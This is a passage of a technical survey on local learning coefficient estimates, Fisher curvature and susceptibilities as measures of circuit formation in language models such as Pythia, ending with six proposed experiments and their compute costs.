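A much simpler measure, the gain Fisher, tracked a component's importance more closely. It is the curvature of the loss at g = 0 when the component's output is multiplied by 1 + g. Changes in the gain Fisher had a median partial correlation of 0.97 with changes in the ablation effect, and this relation was specific to the component. Adding the gain Fisher to the controls reduced the correlation for the Fisher trace from 0.51 to 0.07. The close match between the gain Fisher and the ablation effect is unsurprising because ablation sets g = −1. Still, the gain Fisher can track how much a component matters without sampling or an LLC estimate.

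### A circuit can grow stronger without a higher count

The LLC is supposed to provide more information than curvature by counting how many directions the data constrain. The calculated estimate approaches such a count at a high inverse temperature. Ji and colleagues used a ratio nβ/γ of one million, at which a direction contributes close to 1/2 if its curvature is well above one millionth. Their units scale each weight by its typical size in the final model.

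Unlike the trace, this count was largely specific to the component. Across the 118 components outside the circuit, its changes had a median partial correlation of 0.47 with changes in the ablation effect. Across the 26 circuit components the correlation was only 0.09:

| Measure | Circuit components | Other components |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.09 | 0.47 |
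| Gain Fisher | 0.80 | 0.98 |

The last two rows also control for the Fisher trace, so they show what each measure adds beyond the trace. The contrast for the count appeared among heads and among MLPs separately, so the different mix of heads and MLPs inside and outside the circuit does not explain it.

Ji and colleagues conclude that a circuit component becomes more important by producing larger effects along directions that the data already constrain. They illustrate this with a model that has one parameter θ, equal to 1, and an output with mean sθ and unit variance. Changing θ raises the loss by s²(θ − 1)²/2. If s grows from 1 to 3, the curvature grows from 1 to 9, and the increase in loss from setting θ to zero grows from 0.5 to 4.5. The LLC stays at 1/2 because the data constrain one direction in both cases.

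This is a problem for using the LLC to monitor circuits. The theoretical coefficient does not depend on the size of the curvature, so a more accurate estimator would be worse at detecting this kind of growth. Estimates at ordinary settings may track importance better because they still include curvature. The count could still rise when a component first acquires a role and the data begin to constrain new directions. The count also depends on the resolution. At a ratio of 1,000 instead of one million, its median correlation over all components was only 0.10.

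The extra information in a sampled estimate need not be degeneracy either. After accounting for the Fisher trace, Ji and colleagues found that their wide-ranging sampler's estimates followed how much faster or slower the loss grew than a quadratic would (0.50). This departure from quadratic growth was another trend shared across the model and did not identify a component's role. It may also partly explain why LLC curves and curvature differed in the small language model, although nobody has done the same decomposition for that model.

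### Brackets in synthetic strings and natural text

Ji and colleagues also compared components with one another at the final checkpoint, using a sampler that stayed close to that checkpoint. On synthetic brackets, the rank correlation between the LLC estimates and the ablation effects was 0.64 overall, 0.51 among the heads and 0.80 among the MLPs. The estimates ranked the components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did, so this is mostly a result about curvature.

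On brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16 overall and −0.18 among the heads. The model still used its representation of the stack there, since removing it lowered accuracy from 83.6% to 58.2%. The correlation was still only 0.19 when the researchers weakened each component by 1%, so removing whole components did not cause the low correlation. An LLC estimate averages over many ways of changing a component's weights, while ablation changes its output in one way, so the two need not agree. However, the natural-text sample had only 177 scored brackets, compared with 5,493 synthetic ones.

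The correlation also depended on how the perturbations were scaled. The figures above come from perturbing each weight in proportion to the typical size in its weight matrix. With perturbations of the same absolute size for every weight, the correlation was 0.86 on synthetic brackets and 0.56 on natural text. Neither scaling is obviously right, so the agreement between geometry and importance depends partly on a convention.

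Measuring components one at a time can also miss most of their combined effect when they are redundant. At step 32,000, ablating all eight first-layer heads together reduced the model's preference for the right bracket by 2.80, but the effects of ablating them individually added up to only 0.08. By the end of training, the figures were 1.56 and 1.33, so the heads had become much less redundant. Changes in the sum of the heads' Fisher traces followed the sum of the single ablations (0.71) but not the joint ablation (0.03).

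### Slow trends and timing

Ji and colleagues' first sampling survey of every component shows that a shared slow trend can easily be mistaken for matching timing. They trained a linear probe to recover the distance to the most recent unmatched opening bracket from the model's internal state. The components' LLC estimates rose as the probe improved during training, with a median correlation of 0.75, which fell only to 0.60 after they removed the steady trend over checkpoints. But the correlation between changes from one checkpoint to the next was only 0.05, so the estimates did not show when the representation improved.

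The bracket task limits what the study can show about timing, because Pythia-1B learns the skill gradually and only in part. At the end of training, its top prediction is the right closing bracket 59.5% of the time, or 86% if we consider only the four closing brackets. Unlike the formation of induction heads in the small model, this learning includes no sudden event whose timing the study could measure. A component's LLC could still signal such an event in a large model.

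The study also covers only one model and one synthetic task. A second set of bracket strings gave nearly the same results for a panel of 33 components, which rules out an accident of the particular strings but doesn't show that the results hold for other skills. The components outside the circuit were an essential comparison, because without them the correlation of 0.56 between trace and ablation in the circuit would have looked like a property of circuits. A comparison of this kind was also essential in the toy model of superposition, where the estimate drifted more in runs without the structure of interest.

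### Susceptibilities

Instead of asking how tightly the data constrain a component, one can ask how the component responds to a small change in the data. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, measure this with the susceptibilities that Wang and Murfet later used to steer training. For a component C and a token y that follows a context x,

χ = −covariance of (rise in overall loss when C's weights vary) and (loss on y − overall loss)

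The sampler supplies the varied weights. If three perturbations of a head raise the overall loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 nats, and the loss on a particular token by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 nats, then the token's loss rises by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 nats more than the overall loss. The covariance between this excess and the rise in overall loss is about 0.013, so χ is about −0.013. A negative value suggests that the head helps to predict the token, while a positive value suggests that it makes the token less likely.

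Up to a constant factor, χ approximates how fast the component's refined LLC estimate changes as the token becomes slightly more common in the data. It can therefore show which patterns the component responds to, whereas a single LLC estimate combines their effects into one number.

*Embryology of a Language Model* applies this to the same small language model. Each token in its context gets 16 susceptibilities, one per head. Tokens with similar values appear close together on a two-dimensional map. Most of the variation was again common to the whole network. A single pattern, in which all heads respond in the same direction, accounted for 98.8% of the variation at step 900 and 95.2% at the end of training.

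The remaining variation showed the induction circuit forming. At step 9,000, repeated phrases were still mixed with other tokens on the map, but by step 17,500 they had separated. Over the same period, the share of their variation along the second-strongest pattern rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. This pattern distinguishes the heads of the induction circuit from the others. The timing agrees with earlier measurements of the heads' attention, in which most of the change occurred between steps 8,500 and 17,000. All four training runs developed similar maps, although different heads formed the circuit in each.

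The maps also showed an unexpected cluster of spaces that follow other spaces, which the researchers call the spacing fin. By the end of training, its tokens were arranged roughly by how many spaces came before them. This suggests that the model counts spaces, but the researchers have not found the mechanism. The fin may depend on the model's small vocabulary, which makes separate space tokens unusually common.

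### What susceptibilities need from the checkpoint

These findings do not depend on convergence in the way that a claim about the true LLC does. The sampler can compute a covariance at any checkpoint, and the separation of repeated phrases comes from comparing tokens at the same checkpoint and settings. However, when Wang, Baker and colleagues connect susceptibilities to generalization, they require the checkpoint to remain a local minimum of the population loss as the data change.

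Even so, a susceptibility can mean something different early in training. Consider a model with one parameter, where the overall loss has slope g and curvature h, and a token's excess loss (its loss minus the overall loss) has slope k. With A = γ + nβh as before, the slopes contribute −g·k·γ/A² to the susceptibility. This contribution is zero at a minimum, where g is zero. With nβ = 30, γ = 300, h = 10 and both slopes at 0.5, it is about −0.0002. This is larger in magnitude than the susceptibility of −0.00014 that the token would have at an exact minimum if its excess loss had a curvature of 10 and no slope.

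Before convergence, a negative value can mean that training is about to lower both the token's loss and the overall loss by moving the weights in one direction, even if the component doesn't yet help to predict the token. The measurement is still useful for finding tokens that the model treats alike, but determining when a component takes on a role requires a separate check, such as the attention measurements for induction heads.

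### Clusters in larger models

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) moved from the small attention-only model to Pythia-14M. They measured the susceptibilities of its attention heads for 780,000 tokens in context, 60,000 from each of 13 kinds of text. After removing the response common to all heads, they connected each token to its nearest neighbors and looked for groups of tokens with many connections to each other and few to tokens outside the group.

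They found 510 interpretable clusters. Some contain words that begin a sentence, variable names in mathematics, or commas in lists of email addresses. Many clusters consist of a single token, but the method does more than sort tokens by identity, because it also separated different uses of one token, such as a period in a decimal number and a period at the end of a sentence.

Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters with the modes that Chen and Murfet used to simplify the distribution of text. They write each token's susceptibility as a weighted sum of the model's responses to these modes. This decomposition follows from the linearity of covariance, so it holds at any checkpoint, even one that is not a minimum. The weights depend only on the data, so two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should have similar susceptibilities. However, nobody can compute the modes of real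 text in full, so the link between a particular cluster and a particular mode is still a hypothesis.

The clusters have independent support. Half of them matched features found by sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a model's internal activity into many rarely active parts. Those autoencoders came from the larger Pythia-70M, so the match holds across models as well as methods. The clusters also remained coherent when Gordon and colleagues measured susceptibilities for the same tokens in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

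This is the best evidence so far that measurements around a checkpoint can reveal detailed structure in ordinary single-pass language models, and it does not depend on estimating a true LLC. But Gordon and colleagues measured finished models, so their clusters cannot show when the structure formed or whether an LLC estimate would have detected it.

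## Experiments that would test the transfer

Most of the evidence on language models comes from measuring training runs after they finished. Toy models and language models differ in data reuse, convergence, size and optimizer all at once, so comparing existing models cannot show which difference matters. The six experiments described here each change one thing to test one of the five premises of the transfer argument. Researchers have already run parts of several of them, mostly measuring curvature instead of the LLC.

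### Controls for every experiment

An LLC estimate can move for many reasons besides degeneracy, so all six experiments need the same controls:

1. **Loss.** Compare checkpoints at equal held-out loss, and report the loss of the sampled networks next to each estimate.
2. **Training step.** Compare checkpoints at equal steps as well, to remove shared trends.
3. **Weight scale.** Repeat the main comparison with perturbations proportional to the typical size of each weight matrix.
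4. **Fisher trace.** Test whether the estimate predicts anything that the sum of the curvatures does not.
5. **Preserved predictions.** Measure how far the sampled networks' predictions are from the checkpoint's, and repeat the main comparison with samples that stay close.
6. **Settings.** Choose the sampler settings, the smoothing and the criteria for success on pilot runs, then leave them alone.

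Ji and colleagues provide a direct way to apply the fourth control. They evaluate a purely quadratic approximation of the loss on the same samples that produced the estimate, which splits the estimate into a part due to curvature and a remainder. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that needs less compute. It defines critical sharpness as 2 divided by the length of the shortest step along the optimizer's next update that would raise the loss. Computing this takes five or six forward passes through the network, whereas one LLC estimate for the small language model in earlier experiments took 4,000 sampler steps. Critical sharpness measures curvature in only one direction, so it supplements the Fisher trace but can't replace it.

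For the settings, Hoogland and colleagues advise a step size large enough for the loss to level off within each chain and localization just strong enough to stop chains from escaping to a lower loss. They also found that settings that work well at the end of training can make chains diverge early in training. The pilot runs should therefore cover all of training, and the final analysis should count failed chains instead of dropping them.

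### Repeating the data

The most direct test of data reuse is to train one model for the same number of steps on datasets of different sizes. The two-layer language model with 3.4 million parameters is a good choice, because its stages in single-pass training are already known. Each run takes 50,000 steps of 100 contexts, so it always processes 5 million contexts, or about 5.1 billion tokens:

| Unique contexts | Epochs | Unique tokens per parameter | First repeat after step |
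|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000,000 | 1 | 1,526 | None |
| 1,250,000 | 4 | 382 | 12,500 |
| 312,500 | 16 | 95 | 3,125 |
| 78,125 | 64 | 24 | 781 |

Ten seeds for each of the four datasets make 40 runs. Runs that share a seed should start from the same weights. Duplicated passages should be removed first, and each smaller dataset should then be a subset of the larger ones. Comparing the conditions before any data repeats checks the experiment, because every run is still training on fresh data and any difference must come from chance or a mistake.

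With 64 epochs, the data starts repeating just before the model finishes learning which token tends to follow which, at about step 900. With four epochs, it starts repeating midway through the formation of induction heads. Because repetition starts at different stages, if it changes a stage, the change should show up in some conditions and not in others.

The learning rate should stay constant, as it did in the original run. If a run both repeats data and decays the learning rate, an effect of the decay could easily be mistaken for an effect of the repetition. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes language models with 47 million to 349 million parameters, trained for two epochs on historical Polish text. The second epoch lowered the loss by 0.047 to 0.063 nats, and lowering the learning rate at the end reduced it by a similar amount, another 0.047 to 0.055 nats.

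At 25 per run, there are 1,000 checkpoints to measure. Each needs one estimate on training contexts the model has already seen and another on held-out contexts. The inverse temperature should be 21.7 throughout, because the theoretical value, n/log n, would range from about 6,900 for the smallest dataset to about 324,000 for the largest, and the sampler would then probe the landscape at a different scale in each condition. The size of the smallest dataset should not distort the sampling, since Hoogland and colleagues found in their regression transformer that the number of examples available to the sampler had little effect above some threshold.

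#### Will the model memorize anything?

These four conditions may be too mild. In Lovelace and colleagues' simplest formula, the product that measures damage from repetition is only 2.6 for the 64-epoch runs and 0.16 for the 16-epoch runs, compared with 22.5 for the 300-million-parameter model trained on 200 million tokens. A model this small may lack the capacity to memorize 80 million tokens.

Severe overfitting requires far less data per parameter. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) reports on models with 134 million and 336 million parameters trained on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. Their held-out loss was lowest at about five epochs and had risen by 2.7 to 2.8 nats by epoch 32.

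A fifth condition with 5,000 contexts repeated 1,000 times, or 1.5 unique tokens per parameter, would make the experiment much more informative. This is close to how researchers train toy models. If the estimates do not differ even between these runs and single-pass training, finding no difference at 4 or 16 epochs means little.

The effect of repeating data also depends on the kind of text. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) compares training for up to 12 epochs in models with 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters, each given 2.5 unique tokens per parameter. On web text, the measured loss was lowest at four or six epochs, and was still lower at 12 epochs than at one. On computer code, the best number was about three, and 12 epochs were clearly worse than one. The rule that four epochs are nearly as good as fresh text is not universal either. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025)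 finds, in a theory of linear regression supported by language-model experiments, that the number of epochs that can be used safely depends on the size and distribution of the data. The held-out estimates should therefore cover web text and code separately.

#### Comparing runs at the same loss

For each seed, researchers would interpolate the held-out estimates between checkpoints and compare conditions at the same held-out loss. If the stages do not depend on data reuse, the estimates should agree across conditions and the stages should come in the same order. A consistent gap between the estimates would be evidence that the stages do depend on reuse, especially if the gap appears soon after the first repeat and widens with the number of epochs.

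Agreement needs to be defined beforehand, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that none exists. The estimate rose by 8.62 while induction heads formed, so half of that, 4.3, is a sensible limit on the difference between conditions. If the estimates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 4, then with ten seeds per condition the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 3.8 on either side. It would fit inside the limit only if the observed difference were less than about 0.5. Giving matched runs the same initial weights should narrow the interval, but ten seeds per condition is close to the minimum.

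#### Comparing training and held-out text

Comparing the training and held-out estimates at a single checkpoint is a poor test for memorization because, at the usual settings, the difference mostly measures overfitting. Suppose a checkpoint has a loss of 3.0 nats on its training contexts and 3.3 on held-out ones, and the sampler's perturbations are large enough to raise both to 8.0. The training estimate is then 21.7 × 5.0 = 108.5, and the held-out estimate is 21.7 × 4.7 = 102.0. The difference of 6.5 is 21.7 times the 0.3-nat gap between the checkpoint's two losses, which can be computed without a sampler.

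A useful result would have to hold when the samples preserve the checkpoint's predictions. In modular addition, each memorized pair added to the learning-coefficient estimate. By analogy, training text should give a higher estimate than held-out text in the 1,000-epoch runs. But growing confidence lowers the curvature, which pushes the estimate down. The comparison therefore also requires the Fisher trace and, if possible, a count of constrained directions. If neither the estimate nor the count changes with memorization even in these extreme runs, the account of memorization from modular addition does not extend to text.

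### Lowering the learning rate

Researchers can test whether learning-coefficient estimates depend on distance from a minimum by lowering the learning rate partway through training. This reduces the fluctuations that a high learning rate causes in the parameters, so they settle closer to a minimum.

Researchers would branch copies off the ten single-pass runs from the repetition experiment at steps 6,500, 17,000 and 40,000, then lower the learning rate to zero over 500, 2,000 or 8,000 steps, using the same batches as the original run. The original run, still at its constant learning rate, is the control. A branch may be too short to settle or long enough to learn something new, so researchers should measure attention to check that the branches from step 6,500 have not begun to form induction heads.

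The estimate will probably rise in every branch, because as the model approaches a minimum, the error from the slope shrinks, the checkpoint's loss falls, and the curvature may increase. A rise alone would therefore be inconclusive, and the differences between branches are more useful. In the original run, the estimate was about 7 higher at step 17,000 than at step 6,500. If that difference reflects what the model has learned, it should remain when both checkpoints are closer to a minimum. If it vanishes or reverses, the stages in the original curve partly reflect how far the model was from a minimum.

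Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) ran a very similar experiment on much larger models in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*. They followed five language models through pretraining, added Gaussian noise to the weights, and measured how much the predictions changed, as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. A divergence-based LLC estimator returns almost the same quantity when localization is so strong that the sampler follows only the Gaussian penalty. Two of the models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, trained at a constant learning rate before a final decay. Their sensitivity to noise was flat during the constant phase and rose sharply once the decay began.

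Kalra and colleagues also saw critical sharpness rise during the decay phase in smaller transformers. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters trained with and without decay. Decay led to sharper minima, and the best decaying schedules reached validation losses 0.071 and 0.127 lower than training without decay.

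These results strengthen the suspicion that the learning-rate schedule accounts for part of the smooth rise in Pythia's estimates. At an inverse temperature of 30, a fall of 0.071 nats in the checkpoint's loss would by itself add only 2.1 to the estimate, so any large effect would have to come from the sharper minimum. However, Rofin and colleagues do not claim to have proved that decay causes the increase in sharpness. A 2,000-step branch with a decaying learning rate showed no such increase, which is a good reason to include branches of 8,000 steps.

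### Toy tasks with fresh samples

The opposite approach is to make toy models more like language models. For the toy model of superposition, researchers would replace the 1,000 reused points with a new batch of 20 at every step in some runs, and stop some runs while the loss is still falling. Running all four combinations, including the original setup, would show whether reuse and early stopping matter separately or only together.

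This is the one setting where researchers could check estimates from unconverged networks against exact local learning coefficients, which are 7 for the pentagon and 8.5 for the hexagon. They could stop runs at several distances from each solution and see how soon the estimates rank the two correctly. If the estimates do so only on the flat stretches of the loss curve, there is little reason to trust estimates from a language model whose loss never flattens. The jumps between flat stretches should still occur when training uses only fresh points. If they disappeared, reusing data must have mattered.

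The competition between the nesting and counting rules in *Patterning* could be rerun with new strings generated for every batch. Both rules would still fit the new strings, so adding almost-nested strings should still favor counting. If it didn't, the original result would have depended on reusing a fixed dataset.

The regression transformer has already gone through its stages on fresh data, but its learning-rate schedule could explain part of the result. Hoogland and colleagues raised the learning rate for the first half of the 500,000 steps and lowered it for the second half. The puzzling fall in the LLC estimate ran from step 40,000 to step 320,000, mostly while the learning rate was rising. In the theory of Zhou and colleagues, more gradient noise moves a model toward wider basins, where the LLC estimate at practical settings should be lower. This explanation fits only partly, because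 the curvature began to rise again at about step 120,000, while the learning rate was still rising. Repeating the run at a constant learning rate would show whether the schedule caused the fall. If the fall disappears, a preference for degenerate solutions is not needed to explain it.

### Planting a task in the training text

A monitoring tool has to detect that something has formed in a model even when its users don't know what to look for. Researchers can test this by planting a task in ordinary pretraining text and asking someone who sees only the learning-coefficient estimates to say when the model learned it.

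The task should have a known solution and a sudden onset, unlike bracket matching, which Pythia-1B learned gradually and only in part. One candidate is continuing a repeated pattern of otherwise unused tokens. In 20 runs, the task would enter the training mixture at a randomly chosen step. Ten more runs would use the same tokens in random order, which changes the token frequencies but leaves no pattern to learn. Ablations would then confirm which attention heads carry out the task and when they began to do so.

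A whole-model estimate could easily miss the learning of a rare task. Suppose the task makes up 1% of the contexts and learning it lowers the loss on them by 3 nats. The average loss then falls by 0.03 nats. If the sampled networks' loss stays the same, the estimate rises by 21.7 × 0.03, or about 0.65, which is well below the expected variation between seeds. At 10% of the contexts, the rise is 6.5, which might be visible. The experiment should therefore test several proportions and include estimates for single heads.

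To pass, the estimates must let a reader place the onset more accurately than the overall loss, the Fisher trace or the gain Fisher alone would. They also fail if the reader reports equally clear onsets in the runs with scrambled tokens, which the superposition replication suggests could happen.

### Many seeds of the same model

The fifth experiment can use existing models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides nine new training runs for each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Including the original runs, there are ten seeds per size, and each run has 154 checkpoints. Each seed changes both the initial weights and the composition of the batches, so comparing the runs can't separate their effects.

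Researchers could use half the seeds at each size to find stage boundaries with the plateau method, then check whether the same boundaries appear in the other half. A boundary that recurs in nearly every seed is a property of training at that size, while one that appears in two or three is probably noise. Comparing seeds would also show whether the irregular LLC curves of the smallest Pythia models, including the very large estimate for the 14-million-parameter model, were accidents of single runs. The smaller models lost accuracy on some tasks between steps 10,000 and 100,000, which is some reason to think the irregularities were not accidents.

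A boundary that recurs across seeds could still come from the learning-rate schedule or the checkpoint spacing, which all the seeds share. For instance, a boundary near step 2,000 could reflect the end of warm-up, when the learning rate stops rising.

The LLC boundaries can also be compared with those found by Van der Wal and colleagues, who summarized each checkpoint by statistics of its weights, such as their overall size and variance, and fitted a hidden Markov model that assigns every checkpoint to one of a few states. In the 160-million-parameter model, the state changed at about steps 2,000, 18,000, 61,000 and 100,000, with little variation between seeds. If the LLC boundaries fall at the same steps, the estimates may only reflect the size of the weights. If they fall elsewhere and line up with the formation of known circuits, that would be better evidence that they measure something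 more. Many of those circuits form between steps 1,000 and 5,000, however, and only a handful of checkpoints from that period are available for the comparison.

Two of the 410-million-parameter runs went wrong, with spikes in the loss and sudden drops in accuracy. Their weight statistics diverged from those of the other runs long before their accuracy did. A useful experiment would check whether their LLC estimates diverged too, and whether they did so earlier. Two failures are too few to establish LLC estimates as a warning sign, but it would be discouraging if they gave no warning in either run.

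The same runs offer some evidence on whether training reaches equilibrium. After step 10,000, models from different seeds agreed only moderately on multiple-choice questions (a Cohen's κ of about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and their agreement did not improve. Over the same period, each model's answers moved steadily closer to its own final answers. This suggests the runs were settling into different solutions, but it doesn't rule out equilibrium. A broad equilibrium would also contain many solutions, and any model's answers are bound to get closer to its final ones as training nears its end.

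A better test is whether a seed with an unusually high LLC estimate at step 20,000 still has one at step 143,000, compared with other seeds at equal loss. If training is at equilibrium, the early ranking should fade. With ten seeds, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so the result should hold at several model sizes before anyone relies on it.

### Shifting the coefficient on purpose

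The boldest claim from research on toy models is that the LLC influences which solution training finds. Testing it requires changing the LLC and predicting what the model will do.

One experiment would extend *Patterning* to text. Researchers would add sentences from an artificial grammar to the corpus, chosen so that two rules explain all of them equally well. In ten pilot runs, they would use susceptibilities to find sentences whose extra weight should raise the coefficient of one rule relative to the other. They would record the predicted direction and then train 30 new models: ten with those sentences upweighted, ten with a random set upweighted by the same amount, and ten with a set that affects the early loss equally but should not change the coefficients. They would then test each model on sentences where the rules disagree to see which rule it had learned.

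The third group tests whether the added sentences simply make one rule easier to learn. If that group shifts as much as the first, the LLC explanation fails. Several small changes in weight would be better than one large one, because large changes may have caused one prediction in *Patterning* to fail.

Experiments can also vary the optimizer. Zhou and colleagues derive that the basins SGD favors in the long run depend on the loss plus a curvature penalty, which is weighted by the learning rate divided by the batch size. The derivation assumes that the minima are not degenerate, so its penalty is not the LLC. They tested the ratio by dividing the learning rate by 16, multiplying the batch size by 16, or doing both by a factor of 4. All three changes gave nearly identical loss curves, but dividing only the learning rate by 4 gave a different one. If gradient noise controls the geometry, LLC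 estimates for those three schedules should also agree. If they disagree at the same loss, researchers can test whether compressibility or performance after fine-tuning tracks the estimate.

Fine-tuning can be used to test the selection claim in models with a billion parameters. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of that size on dialogues, using a range of learning rates, and compared them at equal fine-tuning loss. Models trained with higher learning rates had lost more of their general abilities. The selection claim requires this kind of comparison, between solutions that have the same architecture, data and training loss but behave differently on other tasks. Single-pass pretraining rarely allows it. In image classifiers, higher learning rates gave lower LLC estimates and better test accuracy. If they also give lower estimates in these fine-tuned models, a low LLC would go with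 worse retention of earlier knowledge.

Researchers have already had some success predicting behavior from geometry, but curvature is enough to explain it. In SmolLM3, forgetting during fine-tuning increased sharply at the point in pretraining where the learning rate fell and sensitivity to noise rose. Yano and colleagues found that models pretrained without learning-rate decay did better after fine-tuning, despite their higher pretraining loss. Kalra and colleagues found that mixing more pretraining text into fine-tuning lowered the curvature of the pretraining loss along the fine-tuning updates, which helped the model stay in its original basin. The model did better on general-knowledge questions if it stayed in that basin, but better on mathematics if it left. An LLC experiment should count as support for the selection claim only if the LLC predicts behavior better than these curvature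 measures do.

### What the experiments would cost

For the two-layer language model, one estimate uses 20 chains of 200 steps. At the reported training speed of 50,000 steps in six hours on an A100 graphics processor, that takes about 0.48 hours. Urdshals and colleagues needed about 3.5 hours on the faster H200 for one estimate of Pythia-6.9B. If the cost is proportional to the number of parameters and sampler steps, an estimate takes about 25 minutes for the 410-million-parameter Pythia and under a minute for the smallest. These assumptions give the following rough totals:

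| Experiment | Model | New training | Estimates | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated data, five conditions | 3.4 million parameters | 50 runs | 2,500 | 1,500 A100 hours |
| Lower learning rate | 3.4 million | 90 branches | 210 | 140 A100 hours |
| Regression at two schedules | 52,000 | 20 runs | 3,800 | Up to 1,440 CPU hours, plus training |
| Planted task, whole-model estimates | 3.4 million | 30 runs | 1,500 | 900 A100 hours |
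| Many seeds, all checkpoints | 14 to 410 million | None | 7,700 | 1,070 H200 hours |
| Shifted data | 3.4 million | 40 runs | 200 | 340 A100 hours, plus susceptibilities |

Running separate estimates for all 16 attention heads would multiply the sampling compute for the planted-task experiment by up to 16. Using fewer chains would reduce it. Hoogland and colleagues did this for their additional seeds, and the estimates then took about two hours per run on Google's TPUs.

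At 6.9 billion parameters, training replaces sampling as the largest use of compute. A thousand estimates would take 3,500 H200 hours, while a single Pythia-6.9B training run would take roughly 8,600, assuming about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token and 400 trillion operations per second. The 40 runs of the basic repetition experiment would take about 345,000 hours, so only designs that start from existing checkpoints are realistic at that size. Twenty-five estimates along the released run would take 88 hours, and a 2,000-step branch with a lower learning rate would take about 120.

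The learning-rate branches should come first. They need the least compute of the tests on a language model, and if the LLC curve changed shape when the model settled, researchers would interpret the results of all the other experiments differently.
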